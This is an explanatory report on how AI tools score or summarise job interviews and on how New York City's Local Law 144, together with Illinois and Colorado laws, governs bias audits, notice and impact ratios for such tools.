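# Independent bias audits for AI that analyses job interviews: what the rules require and what the evidence shows

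## How AI analyses a job interview, and what a bias audit is

An interview-analysis tool is software that turns a recorded or live job interview into a transcript, summary, score, rank or recommendation. Employers use these tools mostly because they get more applicants than their recruiters have time to meet. A bias audit tests whether a tool's outputs differ between groups of candidates, such as men and women or people of different races. New York City requires one before an employer uses certain hiring software. The city defines "bias audit" more narrowly and requires an independent auditor, who must have no part in making, selling or using the tool and no financial stake in it. Other laws require notice to candidates, record-keeping, or only that the employer not discriminate.

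AI interviews have become common in the United States, but exactly how common is unknown. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,200 American respondents had already had an interview with an AI, up 13 percentage points in six months. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed active job seekers. They may apply to dozens of employers, so the share of employers using AI interviews must be much lower. For example, if each employer had a one in four chance of using an AI interviewer, someone who interviewed with four employers would have a 68% chance of meeting at least one. The research firm Gartner, in figures that HR Dive published, found that only 9% of candidates had completed an AI interview in the third quarter of 2025, a few months before Greenhouse's earlier figure of 50%. Growth can't explain such a large gap in so little time,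 so the two firms must have surveyed different people or asked different questions.

### From a recorded answer to a recruiter's decision

Suppose a shop asks every applicant to describe a time they dealt with an angry customer, and one applicant records a two-minute answer on her phone. HireVue, an American vendor of video interviews, has published an account of what its software does with such an answer.

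An interview recording can yield too little data. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026) includes a chart with a code for such cases, and the recruiter responds by issuing a retake. Candidates with an old phone, a noisy home or a speech impairment will presumably get this code more often than others.

If the recording is usable, a speech-recognition program turns the audio into text. HireVue says the program's average word error rate in English (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) is below 10%, compared with 5% to 10% for human transcribers. A two-minute answer at an ordinary pace is about 300 words, so a 10% rate means about 30 errors. The average can also hide much higher error rates for some candidates. If nine candidates in ten had a rate of 8% and the tenth, with an accent the program handles badly, had a rate of 20%, the average would be 9.2%. HireVue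 states that its scoring models do not consider accent or dialect because they work only on text. That is true of the scoring models, but accent can still affect the score through misheard words in the transcript.

The transcript then goes to a language model. HireVue took RoBERTa, an open-source model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 1.5 million interview transcripts. The resulting model has 19 variants, each for one competency, such as communication or adaptability. The model converts the answer into numbers that represent its content. A regression, a formula that weights those numbers, then predicts the rating a human expert would give. Experts rate answers using a rubric that describes typical behaviour at each level, from novice to expert.

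So the score imitates people. To build the model for each competency, HireVue had a team of trained behavioural analysts rate several thousand answers to a relevant question, and the ratings became the material from which that model learned. If those analysts marked down a certain way of telling a story, the model will have learned to do the same. HireVue's countermeasure is to penalise group differences during training: the procedure looks for weights that match the experts' ratings while keeping the gaps between demographic groups small. The resulting scores correlate with expert ratings at 0.69 on average, over 99,411 answers, according to HireVue. Squared, that is 0.48, which means that the scores account for about half of the variation in what the experts thought. The other half could fall evenly on everybody or mostly on one group, and the correlation is the same either way. (HireVue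 used to score facial expressions as well, but stopped in March 2020, as Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, reported.)

A newer and much cheaper way to score an interview is to give the transcript to a large language model (LLM), a text-trained AI model that can summarise the transcript or score it and give reasons. No one has to collect expert ratings first. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) includes a working example of an instruction for an LLM to rate an interview answer from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth". A 5 means a perfect answer, and a 1 means that the candidate fails to demonstrate the competency regardless of any guidance she gets. The model has to work out what counts as clear or deep from its general training. In that study, answers full of hedges such as "I think" scored lower than confident answers with the same content.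 A group whose members hedge more would therefore score lower, even if the model had no information about who belongs to it.

The choice of what to rate matters as much as the model. The interview system in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) rates candidates' "soft skills" using the Common European Framework of Reference, a scale for language learners, so fluency, vocabulary and grammar all count. That may be reasonable for a sales job, but for a warehouse job it lowers the scores of people who grew up speaking another language, under a label that doesn't mention language. *Invisible Filters* (2025) has a different mismatch. Its LLM received transcripts of video interviews from Indian and British job seekers, along with questionnaire items on qualities such as "positive impression". The description of that quality mentions the influence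 of non-verbal behaviour, which a transcript doesn't record.

Finally, HireVue shows the recruiter the score as a percentile. A candidate at 75% scored higher than three quarters of the comparison group, and the software sorts her towards the top of the recruiter's list. In the chart from HireVue's *Explainability Statement*, the recruiter advances candidates in the top tier (67% and above) and watches the interviews of the middle tier before deciding. For the bottom tier (33% and below), the recruiter watches the interviews if there are too few candidates, and otherwise puts the candidates on hold or rejects them. HireVue stresses that employers set the thresholds and take every decision. That is formally true, but a candidate in the bottom tier may be rejected without anyone having watched her interview, and it is then hard to say in what sense a human judged her. Group differences can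 also grow or shrink at this last stage, because the same scores can produce quite different results for men and women depending on where the employer sets the thresholds.

### Tools that score, tools that summarise, tools that interview

The tools described so far give each candidate a numerical score, so anyone who has the scores and knows the candidates' sex or race can compare the groups. HireVue does this with several statistical tests before it releases its scored products.

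Some tools only summarise interviews and do not score candidates. HireVue's Interview Insights uses an LLM to condense what a candidate said. For live interviews, it can also pick out the questions, mark who spoke when and summarise each answer (HireVue, 2025). The controls HireVue lists for it are tying the summary to the transcript, suppressing unsupported statements and keeping a human in charge. The list does not include adverse-impact tests, and it is not obvious how one would run them. A summary might harm a candidate by leaving out her best example, or by calling her "blunt" where it calls the next candidate "direct", and neither would show up in numbers that an auditor could compare. Recruiters may still rely heavily on the summary. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, warns that managers may treat such narratives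 as hiring decisions instead of as support for them.

Nor is the boundary firm. When an employer combines Interview Insights with scored interviews, the same product writes the explanations of the scores.

An AI interviewer also asks the questions, by chat, voice or video, so unlike the other tools it affects what evidence there is to assess. Two applicants for the same job may get different follow-up questions, and the one who gets better questions has more chances to show their ability. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM acting as judge keeps a running estimate of the applicant's level on each dimension of a rubric, and the questions are meant to make those estimates more certain. In one case, an applicant's résumé implied that a fraud-detection model had gone into use, but the applicant explained that a compliance restructuring had prevented this. The judge removed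 that piece of evidence, noted that the reason was outside the applicant's control, and shifted its estimate slightly from high towards medium. That adjustment seems fair, but an auditor would want to know whether the judge would make the same allowance for every applicant, and no two conversations are alike enough to compare directly.

HireVue also sells an AI interviewer that can optionally score spoken English, including fluency and pronunciation. The company's scored interviews don't assess pronunciation, so a clean audit of one of a vendor's products is weak evidence about another.

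### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the impact ratio

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of her group, for instance by instructing a tool to subtract points from women. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient job-related justification. A tool that rewards confident phrasing could have a disparate impact if women hedge more than men and the job does not call for such phrasing. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers both kinds. In June 2026, however, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, said that the federal employment regulator's application of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions is unconstitutional.

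Disparate impact shows up in counts. Say that 200 men and 150 women complete the shop's interview, and that 90 of the men and 54 of the women go on to the next round. The selection rate, the share of a group's candidates whom the employer moves forward, is 90/200 = 45% for men and 54/150 = 36% for women. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

36% ÷ 45% = 0.80

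Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The shop sits exactly on the line and passes. Had one woman fewer advanced, the rate for women would have been 35.3% and the ratio 0.785, and the shop would have failed. (Where a tool gives scores and nobody has yet selected anyone, New York City's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone scored.)

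The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American agencies adopted in 1978. Failing it prompts further inquiry. According to Mondaq's summary of the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure produces adverse impact must conduct a formal study to show that the procedure relates to the job. The study must establish validity, the degree to which a score measures or predicts what the job requires. Validity and equal selection rates are separate properties. If the shop tossed a coin for each applicant, its impact ratio would on average be close to 1, but it would learn nothing about who can handle an angry customer. A score that predicts performance well may still produce a ratio of 0.7, and the dispute is then over whether the shop needs what the score measures.

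An auditor can also run a counterfactual test instead of analysing real outcomes. The test changes only a signal of the candidate's group, such as name or accent, and checks whether the tool's output changes. This gives better evidence of whether the signal causes a difference in output, but it does not show how the tool treats actual applicants.

### A bias audit and its neighbours

If the vendor's own staff calculate the 0.80, the result is an internal test. The arithmetic is the same as in an independent audit, and an internal team may well have better data, but the two differ in who chose the data and who can withhold the result.

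A validation study tests whether the score predicts or measures what the job requires. HireVue's correlation of 0.69 is partial evidence of this, but it shows agreement with expert raters, who have not seen the candidates at work. In an impact assessment, a vendor or employer sets out what a system is for, whom it could harm and what precautions exist. It may or may not include measured differences between groups. A conformity assessment, a term from European product law, checks a system against legal requirements before it goes on the market. These can include record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight as well as bias.

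Vendors and buyers can easily confuse bias audits with other outside reviews. HireVue answers yes when asked whether it has had an independent audit for bias, and lists three outside reviews in addition to annual third-party bias audits. By the company's descriptions, one review dealt with fairness, one with professional standards for building assessments, and one with procedures. All three may be worth having, but only the fairness review is clearly an audit for bias.

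Every law on interview AI can therefore be judged on what an employer or vendor must do and whether an outsider must do it. A law can require extensive testing but let the vendor do all of it, or require only one simple ratio but have an independent auditor calculate it. Given the same 350 records from the shop, a vendor and an outsider would both calculate a ratio of 0.80. The reason for using an outsider therefore has to be its effect on which records are counted and whether anyone else learns of a lower ratio, such as 0.6.

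## New York City's independent audit requirement

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first in the nation. The law is less than four pages long, and most of the detail is in rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in April 2023. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July that year.

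Whether the law applies depends on the location of the job or employment agency, not on where the candidate lives. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies if the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time, if it is fully remote but attached to such an office, or if an employment agency in the city uses the tool. It covers only people who have applied for a specific position and employees under consideration for promotion. An employer therefore needs no audit to search a bank of old résumés, and the same reasoning would seem to exempt an AI interview taken to join a talent pool before applying for a particular job.

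### Which tools count as AEDTs

To count as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), a tool must use machine learning or a similar technique, issue a "simplified output", and "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion in screening candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the working definitions of these phrases.

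The technique must generate a prediction, such as a candidate's likelihood of success, or a classification, such as a grouping by aptitude. A computer must also determine, at least in part, which inputs to use and how much each one counts. HireVue's regression qualifies because the software learned its weights from experts' ratings. A scorecard doesn't qualify if a manager has fixed the points for each answer, even if a computer adds them up. An LLM that rates answers from 1 to 5 very probably qualifies, since nobody sets its weights by hand. The rules refer to a computer setting weights to make the prediction or classification more accurate, so a vendor could argue, though weakly, that a general-purpose LLM is exempt because its developers train it to predict text rather than rate job candidates.

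A simplified output is a prediction or classification in the form of a score, tag, category, recommendation or ranking. The department's examples include a rating of a candidate's technical skills and a label that assigns a trait to a candidate. The definition excludes tools that translate or transcribe existing text, and the department gives the transcription of a video or audio interview as an example. A transcript alone therefore needs no audit, even if it contains errors, but a score that a tool computes from the transcript can need one.

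The Council left "substantially assist or replace" undefined. Under the rules, it covers an employer who does any of the following:

- relies solely on the simplified output and considers nothing else
- considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any other one
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's judgement

Small changes in weighting can exempt a tool from the law. If an employer gives the AI interview score 40% of the weight and a work sample and references 30% each, the employer needs an audit because the score is the heaviest criterion. If the work sample rises to 40% and references fall to 20%, the employer needs no audit because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, even though it still counts for 40%.

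### A score, a ranking and a summary

The law most clearly covers an interview score from 0 to 100 that the employer uses as its main criterion. It applies even if a manager makes the final decision, because it covers screening at any stage. It also applies even when recruiters watch some of the interviews. If they reject the lowest scorers without watching their interviews, they are relying solely on the score for those candidates.

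A ranking that the recruiter may ignore is harder to classify. It is plainly a simplified output, so whether the tool counts as an AEDT depends on how the recruiter uses it. Suppose the shop from the previous section gets a ranked list of its 350 applicants. The recruiter is free to open any interview, but she opens the top 40, finds enough good people and stops. The ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 310, which looks like sole reliance. The employer could reply that the recruiter used her own judgement to choose among the 40 and that the ranking only put the interviews in order. The rules contain no test for weighing a criterion when nobody has written the weights down, and they don't require the employer to record how recruiters use the list. Calling the ranking "advisory" in the vendor's contract doesn't change whether the tool is an AEDT, because the definition concerns use.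 The same software can therefore be an AEDT at one company and not at another, and the employer is the first to judge whether it is one.

It is unclear whether the law covers a free-text summary with no score. The law defines simplified output as "including" a score, classification or recommendation, so the term could cover other forms, but the rules narrow it to predictions and classifications. A faithful summary of what a candidate said does not predict or classify anything. It is not a transcription either, because condensing an answer means choosing what to leave out. Such a summary therefore seems to fall outside the law, even if it is the only thing the recruiter reads.

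Many summaries also evaluate the candidate. "A confident communicator" assigns a trait to the candidate, and "would do well with customers" is close to a recommendation or a prediction. Either phrase would be a simplified output if it had its own field, but the rules have no provision for one within a paragraph. Even if the law did cover such a summary, the required calculations could not be applied to it, since they are for tools that select, classify or score. The auditor would still have to test for disparate impact, because the law's definition of a bias audit requires it, but would have to devise a method.

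### How the definition became so narrow

The Council's wording could easily cover a score that counts for a third of a decision, because in ordinary English such a score substantially assists the decision. The department's wording covers it only if every other factor counts for less.

The department's first draft, in September 2022, already contained the narrowing. The law firm Proskauer concluded from that draft that the law would probably not reach a tool unless its output was the most significant or only factor in the decision. The department published a second draft in December, with further changes to the definition of an AEDT "to ensure greater focus", and adopted the final rules the following April. The National Law Review, a legal news site, interpreted the final version the same way. It also described the rules as covering an output that serves to "overrule or modify" other conclusions,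 but the adopted text says only "overrule". A low score that turns a recruiter's yes into a maybe modifies her conclusion without overruling it, so the omission of "modify" probably exempts a good deal of everyday use.

In a late change, however, the department dropped the third condition in the December draft's definition of machine learning to widen the scope. Even so, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) says only that the rules "attempt to clarify" which tools the law covers.

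The December draft drew 175 pages of written comment, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), reproduces some of the comments in full. Mike Fetzer supported the law but wanted the city to use Congress's definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning and to remove "statistical modelling" and "data analytics", which would have exempted simpler tools. Those terms are in the law itself, so the department could not have removed them. Another commenter, Tim, objected that the city was regulating software when human recruiters were worse. He wrote that recruiters glance at a CV for ten seconds and keep no record of why they turned someone down. He has a point about the missing record, but software does leave a record, which is a reason to audit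 it. The software company Workday, SHRM and the New York Civil Liberties Union also filed comments.

### Who may audit, and with whose data

An independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit. The department's rules disqualify anyone who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the vendor or for an employer that wants to use the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Because the limits on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, a vendor's former employee who was never involved with the tool could audit it the week after leaving.

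The rules don't mention the auditor's fee. It almost certainly doesn't count as a forbidden interest, since that would rule out all paid auditors, and the department's FAQ expressly allows a vendor to have an independent auditor examine the vendor's own product. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. During the rulemaking, a commenter who signed as Chris warned that auditors are themselves a business and may favour large clients, and said the city should regulate them as other industries' auditors are regulated. The department tightened the definition of independence between its drafts but did not start regulating auditors. The employer remains responsible for having an audit, even when the vendor arranges and pays for it.

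An auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates or employees. The records can come from one or more employers. An employer can rely on an audit of other companies' records only if it gave the auditor its own or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum share for the employer's own records, and they don't require the companies to have been hiring for the same kind of job. If the shop added its 350 records to a vendor's pool of 500,000, they would make up less than 0.1% of the total, and an impact ratio of 0.6 at the shop would have no visible effect on the published figure.

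Employers can also limit the data to a region or period, but the audit should explain why. Under the FAQ, they cannot guess missing data on race or sex, for example by using software that infers it from candidates' names. Candidates who don't state their race or sex go into an "unknown" category, which the auditor counts but leaves out of the calculations.

If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use. The phrase is odd because statisticians apply significance to a difference between groups, not to an audit. The department has set no standard for it and leaves the judgement to the auditor. It has also set no requirements for test data, except that the published summary must explain where they came from and why the auditor needed them. An employer with three years of sufficient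 records is not allowed to use test data. An employer about to use a tool for the first time may use either test data or other employers' records.

### The calculation

For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios as in the shop's example. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses scoring rates, the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. If 110 of the shop's 200 men and 65 of its 150 women scored above the median, the rates are 55% and 43.3%, and the impact ratio is 43.3 ÷ 55 = 0.79. The employer's own pass mark does not affect this figure.

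The auditor does the calculation three times: by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. There are two categories for sex and seven for race or ethnicity, hence fourteen combined groups, and each time the auditor compares every group with the one that did best. The department's rules include an invented example, in which an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit":

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
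|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 8 | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 16 | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Two or more races | 20 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |

Scoring rates vary more across groups that combine sex with race or ethnicity. Hispanic men have a scoring rate of 75%, while only 3 of the 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.33 (25% divided by 75%).

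An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and rate. Because the limit is a percentage, it has little to do with whether a group is large enough to measure. The culture-fit example includes four Pacific Islander men, who are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor must calculate a ratio for them. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900. (Holistic AI, a company that commented on the December draft, had raised the problem of small samples.)

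The department's other example, a résumé screen with 2,571 applicants, gives inconsistent figures for Hispanic applicants. The table for race lists 408, of whom the employer selected 204, and an impact ratio of 0.97. In the combined table, Hispanic men and women add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections, which would make the ratio 0.84. All the other rows agree. The mistake does no harm in an invented example, but the rules do not require anyone to check a real summary for such inconsistencies.

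The rules are less clear on how to audit a tool like HireVue's, which gives each candidate a percentile and also sorts candidates into tiers. The percentile calls for scoring rates and the tiers for selection rates, and the rules do not address a product that does both. When a tool sorts people into groups, the rules require the calculation for each group. In a bottom tier, the "most selected" category would be the one the tool placed there most often, so the worst-off category would get a perfect impact ratio of 1.00.

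### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date and a summary of its results, or a clear link to them, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and must keep all of this information posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool. An audit is valid for one year, after which the employer must stop using the tool or get a new audit.

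Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use an AEDT and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Someone from New Jersey who applies for a job in Manhattan counts in the audit's figures but has no right to the notice. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, objected to the waiting time in its comment to the department. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and said the delay would prolong staff shortages. The final rules kept the ten days but let employers give notice on their websites, and the FAQ adds that such a notice need not name a position. An employer can therefore post one notice, wait ten business days, and from then on use the tool on new applicants as soon as they apply, even though many of them may never have seen the notice.

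Under the law, the notice must allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The rules require instructions for making the request but do not require the employer to provide an alternative. A candidate can ask for a human interviewer, for example, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an accommodation. Candidates can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The employer must answer within 30 days if this information is not already on its website.

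The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so 30 days would cost between $14,500 and $44,000. Missing notices could cost far more, because the law makes failure to notify "a candidate" a separate violation, which seems to mean one for each person. If all 350 of the shop's applicants lived in the city and got no notice, the maximum would be $175,000 for failures that all fell on the first day and $525,000 for failures that all came later. A later section covers how often the city has collected such sums, but the department now has a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their AEDTs.

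### What the law leaves out

The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It omits age and disability because the Council took its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). An interview tool that gave low scores to candidates who stammer, or to everyone over 60, could still have perfect ratios in its published summary.

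An auditor also does not have to assess validity. In the culture-fit example, nobody has to show that the score relates to the job, or even define "culture fit".

The law also sets no passing score. The city's rules do not mention the four-fifths rule, and the department's FAQ states that the law requires no specific action on the results. The employer with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women may publish the figure and keep using the tool, unless other laws prevent it. The FAQ says that federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply, and Local Law 144 preserves candidates' right to sue. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* makes the same point about New York State's disparate-impact provisions. The published ratio could help a candidate's lawyer, which gives an employer some reason to fix a bad result, but also to argue that its tool is not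 an AEDT.

### Pending changes

In late July 2026 the department's rule page still showed only the rules that took effect in July 2023. Three New York City Council measures from 2026 touch on the subject without changing the audit. *Local Law 25 of 2026* uses the definition of an AEDT, but only for a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. *NYC Council Introduction 161* is a bill for reports on a similar subject. *NYC Council Introduction 919* is a bill that would set up an office of AI oversight inside the department to handle complaints under consumer protection laws. Its summary does not mention hiring.

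The most far-reaching proposal is part of a package that Council Speaker Julie Menin presented in September 2026. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that AI systems would have to pass outside validation before companies could sell them in the city. The Council considered the package at a hearing on 5 October. In its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the requirement because it could work as a system of advance approval and catch low-risk products. The Chamber would limit it to high-risk uses and replace approval with assessment and documentation. If the bill passed as the Chamber describes it, it would presumably cover interview summaries that escape Local Law 144, and would put the duty on sellers of the tool as well as its users. The validation might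 not include any comparison between groups.

A federal change could disrupt the existing law sooner. Local Law 144 refers to the categories that employers are "required" to report on the EEO-1. HRCI's *Regulatory Agendas Released* (2026) reports that the EEOC has voted to propose ending that requirement. If the proposal becomes final, an employer could argue that no required categories remain and that an auditor has nothing to test. The city could answer that the Council meant the categories as they stood in 2021. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027 according to the National Law Review. That should matter less, because the department's formula is based on the Guidelines but written out in full in the city's own rules.

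## What US state laws require of interview AI

No state law has an audit requirement like New York City's. Illinois, Colorado, California, Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and Texas all have laws or rules that affect AI in job interviews, but none requires a bias audit, independent or otherwise.

| State | In force in December 2026 | Scheduled | Duty to test for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Notice and consent for recorded video interviews; racial data if AI alone decides; notice of AI use and a ban on discriminatory use | Disparate-impact law, 1 January 2027 | None |
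| Colorado | General discrimination law | Notice, explanation and human review, 1 January 2027 | None |
| California | Civil rights rules on automated decisions | Privacy rules on automated decisions, 1 January 2027 | None, but testing counts as evidence |
| Connecticut | General discrimination law | Notice, October 2027 | None, but testing counts as evidence |
| Maryland | Consent for facial recognition in interviews | | None |
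| New Jersey | Disparate-impact rules | | None |
| Texas | Ban on intentional discrimination with AI | | None, but testing can support a defence |

### Illinois: consent, notice and an unused reporting duty

Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2019) applies when an employer asks applicants for jobs based in Illinois to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse the recordings. Before the interview, the employer must tell each applicant that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get the applicant's consent. The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented, but the Act does not require the employer to consider that person another way, so refusing may end the application. The duties cover only "applicant-submitted videos", which excludes phone and chat interviews and probably live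 video calls with an AI note-taker.

An applicant can also have the recording deleted. The employer must delete it within 30 days of the request and tell everyone who received a copy, such as the vendor, to delete theirs too, including backups. This protects privacy but makes audits harder, because an auditor who suspects that the speech recognition misheard one group more than others needs the audio to check. The Act does not mention transcripts or scores, so those may remain.

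Illinois does not require yearly bias audits, despite its reputation for doing so. The mistake probably comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Report of demographic data*, a section that took effect in January 2022. It applies to employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who got one, of those who did not, and of those they hired. Employers send the report to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by 31 December each year, and by 1 July the department must tell the governor and legislature whether the data show a racial bias. Nobody has to test the tool itself, and the data leave out sex, age and disability. The Act also gives the department no ratio or other standard for deciding what counts as bias.

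On paper, this arrangement has two advantages over New York City's. The analyst is a state agency that no vendor or employer pays, and the data come from each employer's own applicants, so a bad result at one company can't be hidden by pooling its data with those of a vendor's other clients. In practice, the agency has had nothing to analyse. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) records that no employer reported any data for the year to 30 November 2024. The department had told legislators the same thing two years earlier (Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, 2023).

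The word "solely" explains at least part of this. An employer whose recruiter looks over the AI's list before sending invitations can maintain that the AI didn't decide alone. HireVue's position that employers take every decision supports the same argument. Some employers may also be ignoring the duty, since the Act contains no penalty. The absence of reports doesn't show which employers are exempt and which are breaking the law.

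A second Illinois law, HB 3773, is much broader. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act and has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), the law requires employers to notify applicants and employees when they use AI in covered employment decisions, bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and bars uses of AI that result in discrimination against any group protected by state law. Those groups include older and disabled applicants, whom New York City's calculations omit.

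Illinois defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and it expressly includes generative AI. This definition covers tools that summarise interviews, because a summary is content. New York City's law probably doesn't cover an LLM that summarises an interview without scoring it, but an Illinois employer that uses the summary to choose whom to hire very likely has to tell the applicant.

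How and when to tell her is less clear. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026) announced proposed rules in May, with a hearing set for 10 June. On 2 June the department withdrew them to continue working with other state agencies, and it gave no new date. The proposal would have required notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a covered decision, and it listed the analysis of facial expressions or voice in interviews as an example. As Seyfarth describes it, a notice would have had six parts:

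- the developer, product name and vendor
- the decision that the AI influences
- the system's purpose and the categories of data it collects
- the types of job for which the employer will use it
- a contact for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation

The notice described in the rules would have told applicants which product was used to assess them, but not its test results or whether anyone had checked it. Employers must still give notice under the statute, but without the rules they have to work out for themselves what a sufficient notice contains.

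The third Illinois law is the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, or SB 3777, which the governor signed on 31 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Act expressly allows disparate-impact claims under the state's Human Rights Act, according to Kilpatrick's *Illinois Enacts Civil Rights Safeguard Act*. It applies to hiring criteria generally, whether or not AI is involved. An employer can defeat a claim by showing that its criteria serve a legitimate business purpose that a less discriminatory method couldn't meet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Bill to Ban Disparate Impact Job Bias Goes to Pritzker* (2026). The Act may change less for AI interviews than it appears to, because HB 3773 already covers discriminatory results. But it clarifies what an employer has to prove, some of which is hard to prove without testing.

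### Colorado: the law that never took effect

Colorado came closest to requiring regular checks for bias. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have required employers that used high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme and to assess the AI's impact, including the risk of discrimination, at least once a year. Employers could have done these assessments themselves or hired someone else, so the Act would not have required an independent audit. An employer that complied would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

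Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, and on 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Businesses had also objected to the Act's broad risk-management and assessment duties (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The legislature then replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May (Colorado Department of Law, 2026, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*).

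In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) pointed out that the lawsuit could delay the replacement statute too. On 20 November, however, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline for companies to comply.

### Which interview tools Colorado's new law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as hiring. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

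This test covers more cases than New York City's. In the earlier example, an employer avoided the city's audit by giving the AI interview score 40% of the weight and a work sample another 40%. That employer would almost certainly still have duties in Colorado, because 40% is more than a trivial share. The law does not exempt small companies, and it protects out-of-state applicants competing for an opportunity in Colorado.

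Colorado's law does not cover a decision if the AI only summarises, organises or presents information for human review and produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the result. A faithful condensation of an answer therefore seems exempt. "A confident communicator" looks like an inference about the candidate, even inside a paragraph of prose, so Colorado's wording deals with evaluative summaries better than New York City's does. It will still be hard to say whether a given sentence reports or infers. If a candidate describes calming an angry customer, a summary that reads "resolved conflict effectively" partly reports the answer and partly infers how well the candidate handled the situation.

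The attorney general may clarify "materially influence" by rule, and the August 2026 draft offered two alternative standards. Both presumed material influence in certain circumstances and let the employer rebut the presumption, but the second was probably easier for employers to satisfy (Byte Back, 2026). Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that most interview-scoring products would trigger the presumption, as would a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list.

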